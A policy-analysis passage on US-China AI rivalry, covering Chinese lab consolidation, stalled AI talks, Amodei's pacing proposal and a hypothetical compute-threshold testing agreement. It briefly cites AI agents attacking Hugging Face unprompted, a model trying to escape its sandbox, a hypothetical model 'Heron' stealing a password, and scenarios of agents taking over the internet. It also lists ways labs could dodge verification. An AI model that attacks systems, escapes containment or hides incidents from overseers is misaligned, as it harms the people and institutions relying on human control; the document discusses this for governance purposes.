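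These ties can break down in public. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government labelled the company a supply chain risk, which effectively cut it off from government work, according to The Decoder. The researchers who studied PLA procurement objected, and argued that the Pentagon should build closer relationships with the labs, including by having engineers work alongside its staff.

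No Chinese lab is known to have refused the PLA in this way. Anthropic's models were closed, but a lab that publishes its weights could hardly stop the PLA from using them.

The idea of a national project has American supporters too. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence. The US government has not merged the country's labs, but the June 2026 executive order gave the NSA a role in deciding which models officials should see before release. This gives American intelligence officials a known route to an unreleased model. The evidence for a Chinese equivalent is limited to a handful of visits to an office in Beijing.

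### What would happen to safety testing

As long as the PLA uses published weights, outsiders can test the same models, and the PLA learns about a model no earlier than they do. It may learn more than they do because it can test against secret targets, but it doesn't have to share the results with the CAC or the lab.

A classified contract would change this. Suppose the PLA took over Heron in April and cancelled the July release. Military testers could use the weights, the incident log and a version without safeguards, and could find both the browser attack and the stolen password. They would have deeper and earlier access than any Chinese agency is known to have today. Foreign institutes and private Chinese testers would have nothing to examine.

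Deeper access would not guarantee better safety testing. A military unit would mainly want to know whether Heron's attack worked, and might count the stolen password as a sign of initiative. In a merged project, the people who tested Heron might report to the director who had promised results to the leadership. The American tests for nuclear risks avoid some of this problem because a separate government body examines models that Anthropic built. A Chinese project could likewise give the testing to another ministry with the authority to stop the work, which would close the expertise-authority gap for that project.

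A merger would also remove a useful check. Today, a lab that compares models may find a dangerous ability that a rival overlooked in its own. Alibaba, for example, published results on how often Z.ai's model tried to leave its sandbox.

### Signs that consolidation had begun

A government could hide a secret project's models more easily than the preparations for it, which would involve hundreds of researchers and a great many chips. But most of the visible signs of such preparations also have innocent explanations.

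| Sign | Another explanation |
|---|---|
| Several labs stop publishing weights within a few months | The export rules, or a wish to charge for models |
| Well-known researchers from rival labs move to one state institute or stop publishing | Better pay, or trade secrecy |
| One buyer gets most of Huawei's best chips | Rationing during a shortage |
| State appointees replace founders, or founders lose their votes | A new funding round or a legal dispute |
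| Regulators halt several labs' stock market listings | Weak markets |
| The PLA stops asking suppliers for DeepSeek by name | A better model, or more secretive purchasing |
| Party documents call for a single national AI project | Few |

A late model release is weak evidence that a lab has stopped releasing models to work for the army, because a chip shortage could look much the same from outside for several months. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 missed its expected November date, and one of Reuters' sources said the new chip rule could delay it into 2027, according to VOA. Changes in the founders' positions or in the movement of researchers would be better evidence, because a chip shortage gives no obvious reason for either.

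In early December 2026, most signs pointed away from a merged national project. Zhipu and MiniMax sold shares to the public in January, and WireScreen found reports that the other three independent developers were preparing to do the same. Liang still controls the votes at DeepSeek. Moonshot published its best model in November, though Alibaba has kept its latest flagship model closed.

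## Whether a small number of labs makes a US–China agreement easier

Even without a merger, Beijing and Washington each have few frontier labs to deal with, which some people see as an opportunity for diplomacy. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that tariffs and export controls failed to discipline American companies in China because their commercial ties there were too entrenched. It says AI should be easier to control because only about two dozen labs in the two countries work at the frontier, and most have ties to the state. An agreement would therefore bind few parties, but the essay warns that this opportunity will fade as commercial networks grow.

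For such an agreement to work, the Chinese state must also be able to make its labs follow it, and each side must be able to check that the other is complying.

### Few parties, but not a fixed list

By the counts given earlier, the two countries have ten to 16 frontier labs, fewer than the essay's two dozen. Having so few labs would help with testing. If each released two major models a year, testers would have 20 to 32 to examine, only six to ten of them American.

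However, the list of labs changes quickly, so an agreement that named specific labs would soon be out of date. An agreement that defined which models it covers would be safer, because a new lab would be bound as soon as it trained one.

Beijing could almost certainly make its labs obey an order, but it can enforce a rule only against conduct it knows about, and it may not know how labs use their unreleased models. American labs may be harder to bind, since they submit to federal testing voluntarily and the legal basis for the June action against Anthropic is uncertain. Chinese contacts at the World AI Conference told Graylin and colleagues that they were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement.

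Checking compliance is the hardest part, and it depends partly on where the labs train their models. According to Graylin and colleagues, Chinese labs still train their frontier models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, accessed through offshore partners. Washington therefore has some chance of learning about a training run, because the hardware is American and is in a third country. But the November rule on overseas computing requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. If the rule pushes training back into China, it may slow the labs and make them harder to monitor.

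Fewer labs can even make checking harder. A merged national project would leave a single Chinese party, but probably one that published nothing.

### The talks since 2024

The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue under the next US administration. Asia Society says the main reason was that the channel was staffed by generalists, who had neither technical expertise in frontier models nor authority over them.

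In Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to try again. China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described a narrower "protocol", mainly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

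After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments announced the dialogue again and added a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They planned the next round for November. Neither president seemed eager to go further. According to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*, Trump wrote before the visit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed.

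On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, the governments still had not said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

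Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this promise. In his published remarks, Xi called more generally for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

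There is no known public report of a separate dialogue session in November. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Who could deliver what

Bessent leads the American side because the AI talks grew out of the trade negotiations he runs. Trump listens to him, but his staff is small and the Treasury has little experience with AI. CAISI could explain how to test a model, but it can't commit American labs to anything, and its critical reports on Chinese models make it an awkward partner. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, but Asia Society doubts that an intelligence agency belongs in the early rounds of talks.

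China's foreign ministry has announced the dialogue, and Chinese trade negotiators discussed AI with their American counterparts in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Neither the ministry nor the negotiators can test a model. The CAC could promise that labs would submit their models, and Shanghai AI Laboratory could exchange testing methods, but no Chinese body could yet promise a reliable test result for an unreleased model, because none has both the expertise to test it and the authority to require access.

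Chinese contacts asked Graylin and colleagues for the removal of companies from American sanctions and export-control lists more often than for any other concession. CAISI and the Treasury might have little to offer in return, even at a productive technical meeting, because they don't control the lists that matter most to the labs. Advanced chips were also not up for negotiation in September. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer called them "the crown jewels of American technology", according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*.

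### Amodei's case for slowing within the lead

A much more ambitious agreement would slow the development of AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

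Amodei wants labs to start by giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Labs in democracies would then agree on limits, and finally governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He thinks the second step can go only so far without the third, because Chinese projects will overtake American labs if those labs slow down by more than their lead. He therefore wants to widen the lead through tighter chip controls, better protection against theft and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a model on another model's answers), according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

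If American labs slow down while Chinese labs continue as before, the extra time the American labs gain before losing their lead equals the size of that lead. Suppose they are four months ahead and slow to half speed. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after eight months. In that time the American labs make four months of progress, so they gain four extra months. A gentler slowdown would take longer to use up the lead but would gain the same four months.

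Amodei hopes for an extra year or two to make models safer. On these assumptions, the Americans could not gain that much time alone without losing their lead, which gives him a reason to want both a bigger lead and a deal with Beijing. However, *America First*, a speculative newsletter essay, argues that coordinated pacing by American labs would probably also slow open models elsewhere. If Chinese labs depend partly on American progress, the lead would shrink more slowly than in the calculation.

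Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and would benefit commercially from restrictions on them. Since May, it has argued that Chinese leadership in AI would be dangerous because automated surveillance could let a repressive government stop depending on human enforcers. That argument might be right even though it suits the company. Amodei also committed Anthropic to working with the outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals.

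### Qian's reply that no lead will be enough

Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody gave a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that a bigger lead was always better. Amodei's reasoning does suggest a figure, since a one-year lead would allow a delay of roughly one year. But Qian doubts that any figure would settle the question, because fear of China comes from much more than the measured gap between models.

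China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and more power can't replace missing chips. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, although some prominent researchers have returned to China. Qian concludes that neither electricity nor talent would let China catch up during a slowdown, and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI.

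This argument is convincing about electricity and talent but less so about hidden models, because the benchmarks that show China behind cover only models that labs have released. Chip supply limits how far ahead a secret Chinese model could be, but doesn't rule out such a model.

Uncertainty about the labs therefore supports both positions. Someone who shares Amodei's worry can treat that uncertainty as a reason for a larger safety margin, while Qian can point out that no published result will remove the worry. Estimates of the lead range from about two months for Kimi K3.1 Pro to CAISI's eight months for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, so by the calculation above, the gain could be anywhere from two to eight months. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* notes that the two governments and the companies have no incentive to disclose their progress or difficulties. Chinese officials likewise can't see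 what the leading American labs have kept private.

Better testing inside China could also make an agreement easier by changing how its leaders see the risk. In *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* (The New Indian Express), Aditya Sinha describes a mathematical model, developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a race between two countries. In one version, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. That situation ends when the laggard raises its own estimate of the harm a catastrophe would cause, rather than when its chip supply is cut. If the model is right, a Chinese institute that showed China's leaders a dangerous test result might do more for an agreement than another export control.

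### An agreement to test models above 10^26 operations

Suppose the two governments agree that any model trained with at least 10^26 operations must undergo official testing before release. Each country tests its own labs' models. For 30 days, the testers can use the lab's computers to run a version of the model without safeguards. They then send the other government a certificate that gives the model's name, training compute and scores on hacking and biology.

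CAISI would do the American testing, but Congress or the president would first have to require labs to give it access. China would have to appoint a testing body, perhaps Shanghai AI Laboratory, with the CAC ordering labs to cooperate.

At first, the agreement would cover almost exclusively American models, because no Chinese model released by mid-October had reached the threshold. Even GLM-5.3, despite its hacking skill, would have been exempt. American negotiators would probably insist on a lower threshold, such as the European Union's 10^25.

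American officials could repeat the tests on an open Chinese model after its release, but Chinese officials would have to rely more on the certificate for a closed American model. Neither side would see the other's internal records.

Even the threshold would be hard to verify. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters that process each token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. Suppose Heron uses 200 billion parameters for each token and its lab trained it on 90 trillion tokens:

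6 × (2 × 10^11) × (9 × 10^13) = 1.08 × 10^26

Heron needs a test. If the lab reports 60 trillion tokens instead, the result is 7.2 × 10^25 and Heron is exempt. An inspector with the weights could work out the number of parameters, but would need the training records to find the number of tokens.

| What the lab does | Does it break the agreement? | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Releases a model it has declared, without a certificate | Yes | Both governments, at once |
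| Understates the number of training tokens | Yes | Someone with the training records |
| Gives testers a weaker version than it releases | Yes | Anyone who retests open weights; possibly nobody if the model is closed |
| Trains Heron in Malaysia and does not declare it | Yes | Perhaps the data centre's operator |
| Uses Heron internally and never releases it | No | The lab |
| Trains a smaller, exempt model on an unreleased model's answers | No | The lab |

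The last two rows describe loopholes that the lab could use without lying. If Heron took the password in April, the agreement would not require the lab to tell either government.

Sinha compares this problem to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but not underground. An AI agreement could cover released models and leave internal ones for later. Amodei's proposal for a speed limit on AI self-improvement would be much harder to enforce. He compares it to the SALT agreements, which capped American and Soviet missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but from outside, a data centre that is training a new model looks like one that is serving customers.

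Permanent evaluators inside the labs could close some of these gaps by reading the token count and the incident log. But if each country used only its own evaluators, the other would still have to trust their reports, and neither is likely to let the other's officials into its best labs soon.

### Shared tests and mutual recognition

Asia Society expects the talks to take at least one or two years and to produce a mix of technical channels, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures instead of a single treaty. The Center for American Progress argues that such cooperation requires mutual self-interest but not trust.

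Shared test methods are the easiest place to start. Shanghai AI Laboratory already uses UK AISI's evaluation software, and the two sides can test open-weight models without revealing a secret one. CAISI and the laboratory could both test Kimi K3.1 Pro, compare their scores and work out the reasons for any differences. This would show whether they can measure the same thing, though it would teach them little about unreleased models.

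Mutual recognition means accepting the other side's result without repeating the test, so the two sides would first have to agree on details such as the number of attempts. Kimi K3 finished the simulated network only once in ten attempts, so a second institute could honestly have reported no successes. A hundred attempts would make that disagreement much less likely but would not stop a tester from hiding a bad result to protect a national champion.

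### Incident hotlines

Graylin and colleagues describe a proposal for a shared definition of an AI incident, a common reporting format and thresholds for deciding which incidents are urgent. They cite the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement as a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed it while expecting to remain adversaries. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a lab may be the only party that knows about its own incident, while both navies could see a near-collision.

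A hotline would be most useful when an incident crosses a border. If an American lab's agents escaped and attacked a Chinese bank, Washington could tell Beijing that it had not ordered the attack and help stop it. But a government can pass on only what its labs have told it, and a lab in either country might not report a case like Heron's password.

Greer has pointed out that most governments have no AI department, so it is unclear whom to call. Naming an office on each side would be a small step, and neither country would lose any advantage in AI by doing it.

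### Cyber or biological risk as a first subject

Graylin and colleagues think proposals about loss of control are unlikely to make much progress with Chinese regulators. They see better prospects for cooperation against people who misuse AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons.

Hacking is the easier of these dangers to measure, and both countries have experts and test ranges. It is also the more sensitive subject, because the US government accuses Chinese hackers of targeting American infrastructure, and a good test of offensive skill can reveal the tester's own abilities. The two sides could still exchange warnings about criminals who use a particular model, or about flaws that a new model has made easy to exploit.

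The two governments have a clearer common interest in biology, because neither wants a terrorist group to get an AI model's help with a pathogen. Asia Society thinks nuclear, biological and chemical risks may be the most tractable early agenda for technical exchange. But China's AI testers lack strong links to the expertise in its biosecurity bodies, and some of the most useful test questions are too dangerous to share. The first exchange could therefore cover how to test a model's refusals and how to screen suspicious requests, while each country kept its most dangerous questions secret.
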